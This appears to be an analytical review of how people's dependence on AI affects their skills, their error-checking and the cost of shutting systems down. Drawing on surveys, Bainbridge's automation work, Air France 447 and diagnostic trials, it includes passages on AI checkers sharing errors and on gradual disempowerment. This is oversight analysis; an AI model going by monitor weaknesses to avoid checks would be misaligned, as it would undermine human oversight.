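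One participant in Argentina used a chatbot at three in the morning to get through the wait for medication to take effect. Another, in South Korea, confided in Claude during a difficult time with a friend and came to regret it because the friendship ended. One person could easily have both experiences. Loneliness, rather than the chatbot, could also produce the link between benefiting from a chatbot and fearing dependence on it, since people with nobody else to talk to gain more from its company and have more reason to fear needing it.

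The interview may have strengthened the link between benefit and harm, because it asked people for a hope and then for whatever might run contrary to it. Anthropic replies that this would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. That range rules out only a uniform effect. The questions could still have affected some pairs more than others, because a person who hopes for comfort from a chatbot has an obvious matching fear to name, unlike a person who hopes to start a business.

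The appendix figures that Hybrid Horizons relays are better evidence that use matters. The average correlation between mentioning a benefit and mentioning its matching harm was 0.20 among people speaking from experience and 0.07 among people speaking of what they expected, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Hybrid Horizons concludes that people discover the harms of AI by using it. That may be right, but Anthropic interviewed each person only once, so it can't show which came first, and heavy users may just have more to say about everything.

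### Teachers, students, tradespeople and lawyers

Twenty-four percent of teachers reported seeing signs of cognitive atrophy, the highest share of any occupation, compared with 19% of academics, 16% of students and 4% of tradespeople. But more than half of students had experienced learning benefits, the highest share, followed by 45% of tradespeople.

Teachers were presumably describing their students. A teacher with 120 students could notice atrophy in any of them, while an electrician could mostly notice it only in themselves, so the 24% can't be taken to mean that atrophy is six times as common in classrooms as in the trades. Teachers also see the same students' work for months and can compare it with that of earlier classes, which makes a decline easier to notice.

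American college teachers are even more pessimistic. *How college faculty assess the present and future of higher education* (American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, 2026) reports a survey of 1,057 of them in late 2025. Of those surveyed, 95% said generative AI would increase students' overreliance on it, and 90% said it would diminish students' critical thinking. The organisers recruited teachers through their own mailing lists, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. The teachers were also predicting effects on other people.

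The main problem for lawyers was wrong answers, and nearly half had experienced AI's unreliability themselves. But they also reported the highest rate of better decisions thanks to AI. Errors are easier to catch in law than in much other work because a lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. One lawyer in Israel who used AI to review contracts feared losing the ability to read them alone, which would make errors harder to catch.

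People without a job were twice as likely as others to describe experiencing emotional dependence. Healthcare workers were more likely than average to mention both emotional support and emotional dependence.

### Does it matter whether people choose to learn?

Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn ("volitional" learning), and that students in schools and universities are more likely to use it as a shortcut. A student can get the grade by handing in a chatbot's essay. One South Korean participant described earning excellent grades by memorizing AI's answers. But a plumber who wants to understand trigonometry gains nothing from correct answers that make no sense to them.

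The difference between students and tradespeople fits this idea, but other explanations also fit. Students take exams, which expose what they failed to learn, while a plumber studying trigonometry in the evenings may never be tested and so may never discover a gap. Many tradespeople were also using AI for things they had never been able to do, such as writing code, so they had no existing skill to lose, although they may fail to acquire one.

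Self-employed researchers and people without a job showed a similar pattern to tradespeople. This supports the suggestion, because researchers do mental work all day and have plenty of skill to lose. But like tradespeople, they tend to work alone, with no examiner and few other learners to watch.

Required learning also differs from required use of AI, and the occupational figures don't separate the two. Hale (2026), in *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'*, reports that students feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could. A student might love history and still use a chatbot because everyone else on the course does. An artist in Anthropic's earlier trial similarly worried about having to keep using generative AI to stay competitive. Stopping would put people in this position at a disadvantage even if they had kept all their skills, because their rivals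 would keep using AI.

A fair test would compare people learning the same subject with the same AI, some for a grade and some out of interest, by examining them all without it. Until someone runs that test, it is a reasonable guess that using AI does less harm when people learn out of interest.

### East Asia and the West

In East Asia, 18% of participants worried about cognitive atrophy, compared with 16% worldwide. According to Anthropic, people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while people in East Asia worry more about how using it affects people.

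The figures support the first half of that summary better than the second. Only 12% of East Asian participants mentioned gaps in governance, compared with 18% in North America, and 7% mentioned surveillance and privacy, compared with 17% in western Europe. Atrophy stands out in East Asia mainly because people there mentioned other concerns less often.

With about 10,000 East Asian participants, a two-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still come from differences in who uses Claude in each region, or from Claude sorting Korean or Japanese answers slightly differently from English ones. Nearly half of all participants were from North America and western Europe, so the worldwide average is weighted towards Western opinion and may understate the contrast.

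### The Elon University poll

Rainie and Anderson report on 1,505 American adults, including 1,163 users of large language models. Thirty-nine percent said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, 51% said they were lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% felt at times that they were cheating.

If the 2026 question worked the same way as the one in Elon's previous poll, about half of the 39% may have only rarely felt they were becoming too dependent. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports that the earlier poll asked whether users had *ever* felt this way, and 33% said yes. Only 4% had felt it "a lot of times", while 12% had felt it sometimes and 17% not very often.

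The two polls do not show that dependence is growing. Elon asked only 261 people the question in 2025, and the seven-point margin of error is larger than the six-point rise. The share who felt lazy barely moved, from 50% to 51%. The polls may also have covered different groups of users, because the 2025 poll included anyone who had ever used a language model, while the 65% adoption figure for 2026 refers to use in the past week.

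The same users were far more likely to say that AI had improved their abilities than that it had harmed them:

| Effect of AI on the user's own | Improved | Worsened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% |
| Decision-making | 39% | 6% |
| Social skills | 18% | 9% |

Other surveys of personal experience are just as positive. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI's overall influence on their lives was positive and about 4% said it was negative.

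Elon's results on dependence and critical thinking are hard to reconcile. While 39% of users felt overly dependent on AI, only 8% reported worse critical thinking. Even if everyone in that 8% also felt overly dependent, about four-fifths of the users who felt overly dependent did not think their critical thinking had suffered. They may have felt guilty about a harmless habit, or they may have lost some ability without noticing.

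A separate Elon survey covered people who use AI for emotional or social purposes, about 27% of American adults online. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) found that 45% of this group called AI just a tool and 17% called it somewhat like a friend or confidant. Yet 38% said that losing access to AI would feel like a personal loss, according to Shimabukuro's (2026) account of the survey. So at least a fifth of the group would miss AI even though they don't regard it as a friend. People can feel such a loss without being emotionally dependent, as they do when a favourite café closes.

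### What users do about it

Two-thirds of users in Elon's main poll said they cross-check AI's answers against other sources, and 46% said they compare several models. Half had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly. These are useful precautions against wrong answers, but they don't keep users' own skills in practice. Comparing models can also fail when they share a flaw.

Precautions against losing a skill seem to be less common. In Anthropic's trial with professionals, 55% of the general workforce sample expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future. A quarter of those people, or about 14% of the sample, set limits on their use of AI. One educator always wrote lesson plans without it. Most of the anxious group had some plan, but it was often to take on different work.

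### What self-report can miss

People tend to judge their own abilities by the work they produce, and AI now contributes to much of that work. An accountant whose reports have become clearer since they began using a chatbot to draft them may sincerely say that their writing has improved, even though they may not be able to write a clear report alone.

Users can misjudge how they use AI. In the trial with professionals, 65% said AI mainly worked alongside them and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, users worked with Claude on 47% of tasks and handed over 49%. The records came from different people, and some users may have reworked Claude's output after the chat ended, so the gap doesn't prove that the professionals misjudged their use. But their own accounts leave some doubt about how accurately they judged it. All 125 creative workers in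 the trial wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a conversation helped them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. A small share of them undermined users' decision-making, and users at first rated those conversations well. A survey taken immediately afterward would have recorded a benefit.

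In Elon University's 2025 poll, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a language model. This figure leaves out any mistakes they hadn't noticed.

Self-reports can also exaggerate dependence. People who hear every week that chatbots make them mentally lazy may feel guilty about asking one for a recipe and tell a pollster that they are becoming too dependent. Others may say they depend on any tool they'd be annoyed to lose. People's guesses about how much losing AI would disrupt their lives can be misleading in the same way.

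## How dependence could make AI failures more harmful

Surveys can measure whether people feel dependent on AI, but not whether dependence makes AI failures worse. In theory, it could do so in four ways. People might catch fewer of AI's errors, or find it too disruptive to switch off a faulty system. A single fault might disable both an AI system and its backup. Over time, people might lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. Each argument rests on assumptions that may be false, and the numbers in all the worked examples about the accounts office are invented.

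### Weaker checking

When a machine takes over a task, people usually still have to monitor it and step in when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation makes both jobs harder, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, but one who has spent months watching a screen tends to overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own handling. Yet people mostly have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm has to act on very little information.

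Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, nobody can check those decisions by working them out again. For example, an accountant can check a sum by adding it up again, but can only judge whether a forecast based on 10,000 transactions looks plausible.

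Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that their operators had learned by running the process manually and that later operators would not have. The same could be true of an accounts office, where the people who now check AI's reports learned what a good report looks like by writing hundreds of them.

The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how badly things can go when pilots have to take over from automation. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic at night and the captain was resting. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and in less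 than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flight limits. It stalled because its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the speed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most.

Neither copilot had any in-flight training at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. Autopilots normally fly airliners at that height, and the BEA concluded that training did not make up for pilots' resulting lack of practice. So the copilots had probably never properly learned to fly by hand at high altitude, rather than learned and then forgotten.

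The aircraft's design also contributed to the crash. It displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so raising the nose could silence it and lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again. Crews on earlier flights had tended to treat stall warnings as false alarms. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed a 2023 acquittal and convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, calling them "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The aviation magazine Airways reported that the court held the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training.

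This verdict fits Bainbridge's argument better than it fits the simpler explanation that automation made the pilots incompetent. She blamed designers who automate whatever they can and leave people to do the rest with little support.

Whether weaker checking leads to more harm depends on how fast checking declines compared with how fast AI improves. If a share *e* of reports contain an error and a checker catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of reports with an uncaught error is *e*(1 − *c*). In a hypothetical office, an AI model makes errors in 5% of reports and an accountant catches 90% of them. Out of 1,000 reports, 50 contain an error, the accountant catches 45 and five reach clients. The office then switches to a model that makes errors in only 1% of reports. Because errors are now rare, the accountant checks less carefully and catches only 40% of them. Out of 1,000 reports,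 ten contain an error, the accountant catches four and six reach clients. Uncaught errors have risen from 0.5% to 0.6% of reports, even though the new model makes one-fifth as many errors.

If a model makes one-fifth as many errors, the accountant can miss five times as large a share of them before clients are worse off. In this example, that share could rise from 10% to 50% without more errors reaching clients. Clients are worse off here only because the accountant now misses 60%.

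The best objection is that AI may improve faster than checking declines. Once this office's model makes errors in fewer than 0.5% of reports, clients will receive fewer bad reports than they did at the start, even if nobody checks anything. This holds for routine errors of similar size, but the formula counts a misspelled name and a missing £20,000 as one error each. If the accountant still catches the misspellings but no longer notices the missing money, losses can grow while the number of errors falls. The formula also leaves out days when the model isn't working and the office needs someone who can write a report.

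Practice can also slow the decline in checking. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. An accounts office could have its accountant write every twentieth report without AI. This takes time, and managers will find it hardest to justify when the AI almost never fails. Yet Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

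### Costlier shutdown

Noticing a fault helps only if someone can act on it without losing too much. Suppose stopping an AI system causes a loss *C* but prevents harm *H* if the system is faulty. Stopping is then worthwhile only when the probability of that harm is greater than *C*/*H*.

In another invented case, a fault in an office's AI system would cause £1 million of harm. While the office still has accountants who can do the work, stopping the system costs £10,000, so the office should stop it if the chance of a fault is above 1%. After the accountants leave, stopping it costs £200,000, because the office has to hire temporary staff and compensate clients for late reports. The office should then stop the system only if the chance of a fault is above 20%.

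Suppose the office then finds a bank statement that doesn't match its ledger, and estimates a 5% chance that the AI is misclassifying expenses for every client. With its accountants, the office would sensibly stop using the AI and lose 10. Without them, stopping would cost so much that it would be better to carry on and accept an expected loss of 50. Dependence has therefore raised the expected loss by 40. At a 15% chance of a fault, the difference would be 140. An office that decides well accepts the smaller of two losses, the cost of stopping or the expected harm from carrying on, so it never expects to lose more than the cost of stopping. Dependence raises that cost, and so raises the most the office can expect to lose.

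This calculation assumes that the office can estimate the probability, that stopping prevents all the harm, and that the office itself would bear the harm. The last assumption is often wrong. If clients and the tax authority would bear 800 of the 1,000, stopping would save the office only 200. Stopping also costs 200, so the office would gain nothing even if it were certain of the fault. The second assumption fails when a system acts faster than people can respond, as Norbert Wiener feared.

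Bainbridge advised making shutdown automatic wherever it is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, can't simply stop, so a person or machine must stabilise them first. If a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought that nobody should build the process.

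A high cost of stopping can be a sign of success. An office that has used AI to take on hundreds of extra clients has more to lose by stopping, but it may earn more from them each year than it would ever lose by ignoring warnings, so not every rise in the threshold should be treated as a loss of safety. Part of the cost of stopping is losing the AI's benefits, as would happen with any useful tool. The rest comes from having let the alternatives disappear, and a fallback can reduce it. If the office in the example gets one 15% warning a year, a fallback that brings the cost of stopping back down to 10 would save it 140 a year on average, so it would be worth paying up to that much to maintain one.

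An office also usually has options between stopping everything and carrying on. It could switch off only the feature that classifies expenses, go back to last month's version of the model, or have people review its largest accounts for a week. These options are less disruptive than stopping everything, but each requires something a dependent office may lack, such as staff who can review accounts or a supplier that still offers the old version.

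### Failures with a shared cause

The obvious fallback for an AI service is another AI service. A hypothetical office uses two, each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But if a fifth of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a fault at a data centre that both use, that cause alone takes both down for 0.1% of the year. Including the few minutes when separate faults coincide, the office has no AI for about nine hours a year, roughly forty times as long as if the failures were independent.

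A less reliable backup can therefore be better than a more reliable one if it doesn't share the main system's weaknesses. Suppose the office replaces its second AI service with a manual procedure that fails 5% of the time, ten times as often, but for reasons unrelated to the AI. Both the main service and the backup would then be down at the same time for only about two hours a year, leaving the office unable to work.

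Nobody knows what fraction of failures most pairs of services share. For many users, nine hours of outage a year would be inconvenient but not dangerous, though the risk would be greater for a hospital than for an accounts office. Outages are also easier to notice than wrong answers that two working systems both give.

Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

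Some of this overlap may be misleading, because when an answer key is wrong, accurate models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error. Faulty answer keys can't easily explain the results of a benchmark on Colombian law, where models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often produced a wrong one.

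Shared errors matter most when one AI system checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both are fooled is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

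The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from failing on the same claims. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations in tests of 15 models that are published for anyone to run. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family (related models from one developer) and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Switching to a checker from another family only slightly reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. So an office that buys its auditing software from a different AI company can't assume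 the auditor is independent. It would probably gain more by choosing the more accurate checker, whichever company made it.

In these tests, the models judged fixed statements, so the results may not predict how often they would catch each other's mistakes in a long report. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used one model to grade others. The grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

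Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and then separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models answer both questions wrongly, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

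Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many institutions to make decisions "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop across a region. By 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, were using the same service to screen job applications, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). If that service misjudged an applicant, the applicant could expect the same result from many employers.

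Using several models doesn't fully solve this problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. That baseline is low, though, because good employers would also agree in rejecting applicants who couldn't do the job.

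Monoculture, where many people rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even without a sudden fault or attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a group can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each member alone. When employers judge applicants separately, one may spot a strong applicant whom the others missed, and that chance disappears if they all use the same ranking.

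*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that relying on a shared algorithm is less dangerous than many researchers have supposed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even if they do, a candidate rejected by one firm may be the next firm's first choice, because the first firm's hire is no longer available. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, since investigators have only one system to examine.

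They accept that separate algorithms can provide more information when each is as good as the shared one. A single system that combined all of them could do as well or better, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice. The vote on Colombian law suggests that simple ways of combining models may not be enough.

Their argument about jobs works because the number of jobs is fixed, so one applicant's loss is another's gain. It doesn't apply to errors of fact. If two hospitals use the same model and it misses the same tumour at both, no other patient gets a better diagnosis as a result. The advantage for investigators still applies, because once someone finds the fault, the developer can fix it for every hospital at once.

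### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out in six steps how people could lose influence over society without any AI system malfunctioning:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
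3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
6. If enough systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

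Governments illustrate the second and third steps. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people because they depend less on taxing them.

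People might stay rich for some time while this happened. In the milder version of the scenario, the economy grows and people have plenty to spend, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice the change and stop it. They reply that growth could hide the change, and that a company or country that held back would lose out to rivals that did not. They also argue that measures to protect people could move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would recover some spending power but would depend on the government for it, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

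The other objection is that new technology has usually made people better off in the end. The reply is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move to other work. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new work they might move to. The reply depends on that prediction being right. If people keep an advantage in a large share of jobs, whether through skill or because customers prefer a person, institutions will still need them and the third step of the argument will fail.

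*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and similar writers assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. AI development depends on investors, customers, power stations and governments, so a severe slump, a war or a political backlash could slow it before people lost control. But if the economy kept growing, as in the milder version, AI companies would have the money to carry on, so slow disempowerment would not necessarily interrupt progress.

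Another weakness is that people may be better able to keep influence over institutions that don't need their work than the second step implies. Most pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments take great care not to offend them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that well-established rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped produce them. They don't prove that rights would survive if hardly anyone's work mattered, since pensioners live among workers and Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and army.

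The conditions that would test the argument are still far off. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and generative AI still accounts for only a small share of American work hours. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. If both rose steadily and workers' share of income fell, there would be more reason to take the forecast seriously.

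### Electricity, satellite navigation and specialists

Most dependence does people little harm. Few people could generate their own electricity, many drivers would struggle to find an unfamiliar address without satellite navigation, and patients rely on surgeons to remove an appendix. People gave up those abilities, or never acquired them, and in return got light at night, fewer wrong turns and competent surgery. Depending on AI may be one more step in the division of labour. If so, an accountant who no longer writes reports can spend the time advising clients.

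Automation can also make dangerous work safer. Flying has become far safer as it has become more automated, though better engines, weather forecasts and training also helped. Investigators write detailed reports on crashes such as Air France 447, but not on crashes that an autopilot prevented. Bainbridge described an experiment in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots handling an aircraft emergency planned further ahead when using autopilot, probably because it freed them to think. So automation that reduces people's practice can also give them more time and attention to deal with a failure.

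Dependence on AI is most like dependence on older technologies when users can easily tell that something has gone wrong. Everyone in a building notices when the electricity goes off, and a driver can usually see that a navigation system is directing them into a lake. Similarly, a programmer who asks an AI for code to sort a list can run it and check the result. But an AI-written report with one wrong figure looks the same as a correct one.

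Losing a skill is also less dangerous if some people keep it. Households can safely forget how to make light without electricity because engineers know how to repair the grid. Bainbridge quoted an earlier paper's observation that even highly automated power networks need people to supervise, maintain and improve them. Similarly, an accounts office can safely lose its report-writers if it can hire others at short notice, but not if every office has stopped training them or if the only accountants available learned the job by approving AI's drafts.

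Hospitals depend on the grid but keep generators and test them regularly. Offices that depend on AI would need an equally reliable fallback that doesn't run on the same model or in the same data centre.

Specialists such as doctors are harder to compare with AI, because they can make mistakes that a patient would never spot. Patients accept this partly because doctors have to qualify, can lose their licence and can be sued for carelessness. Patients can also get a second opinion, which is useful because two doctors often make different mistakes. The results on shared errors suggest that a second opinion from another AI model is less useful than it appears. Specialists also need their clients as much as their clients need them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this mutual dependence.

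Finally, people know from long experience how often older technologies fail. Mains electricity behaves much as it did last year. But when a supplier changes an AI model, an office's checks of the old version may be a poor guide to the new one. The office could test each new version on a few hundred old reports whose errors it already knows, but this would work only if it still employed someone who could tell a new kind of error from a correct answer.

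## Experiments on whether people catch AI's errors

Researchers test whether people catch AI's mistakes by giving them problems with known answers, along with AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They compare the results with those of people who had no advice or only correct advice. Some studies use a real AI system that makes its own mistakes, while others plant errors in its output. In most of these trials, people do better with AI than without it, but they accept many of its wrong answers and reject some of its right ones.

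### A worked example

Suppose an accountant reviews 100 invoices with an AI system that labels each one valid or invalid, and the system labels 20 of them wrongly.

| | Accountant accepts the label | Accountant rejects the label | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (underreliance) | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 12 (overreliance) | 8 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |

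Because there are only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. The accountant therefore ends up right about 80 invoices, counting the 72 correct labels they accepted and the eight wrong ones they rejected. The AI alone would have been right about the same number, because the accountant corrected eight of its errors but also rejected eight of its correct labels.

The accountant accepted 84 labels, but that total is a poor measure of their judgment. Someone who accepted 84 at random would have let through about 17 of the 20 wrong labels. The accountant let through fewer, so they can tell right labels from wrong ones to some extent. Telling them to be more suspicious might not help. If they then rejected five more wrong labels but also ten more right ones, they would judge only 75 invoices correctly.

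The table doesn't show whether the AI changed the accountant's mind, because the accountant might have labelled many invoices the same way without it. Researchers can find out by including a comparison group that works without the AI's advice, or by asking participants to answer before and after seeing the advice.

### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment of this kind. According to Aviation Today (2000), eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better.

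Students with the computer made errors of omission when they missed a problem because the computer had not warned them. They made errors of commission when they followed a wrong recommendation even though their instruments contradicted it.

Most trials with language models give participants an answer to every question, so they measure only errors of commission and may miss much of the problem. A list of sources can help someone judge an answer but can't alert them to an issue the AI never raised.

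Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

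### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, whenever they wanted. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations on three of the six cases.

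Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed advice probably lowered scores among physicians who read it by more than these averages show.

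The Pakistani trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison, and wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The Pakistani trial also gave physicians wrong advice in half of the cases. A better model would mislead them less often, but they might trust it more.

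Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made by itself. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, answers from the passages it finds and cites them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question without CORA, then saw its answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

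The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these. They did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

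These last figures come from very few decisions, and they don't prove that convincing sources caused physicians to switch. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. Everyone also answered each question twice, so some of the overall improvement may have come from the second look. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what happens in a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials in this field have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask next.

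### Rejecting good advice

The physicians in CORA's trial lost more right answers by rejecting good advice (underreliance) than by accepting bad advice (overreliance). In 61 of the 171 decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician did not adopt CORA's answer. Physicians lost 17 right answers through overreliance. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA itself was right in 87.5% of decisions, about five points more often than the physicians who used it. Physicians who always chose correctly between their own answer and CORA's would have scored 94%.

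An earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that access to GPT-4 did little to improve physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access may have dismissed its good advice or failed to ask for it in a useful way, but the scores don't show which.

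Evidence from radiology points more clearly to underreliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

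Combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when they were worse. In one set of experiments included in the analysis, people identified birds in images with 81% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and people using the AI with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

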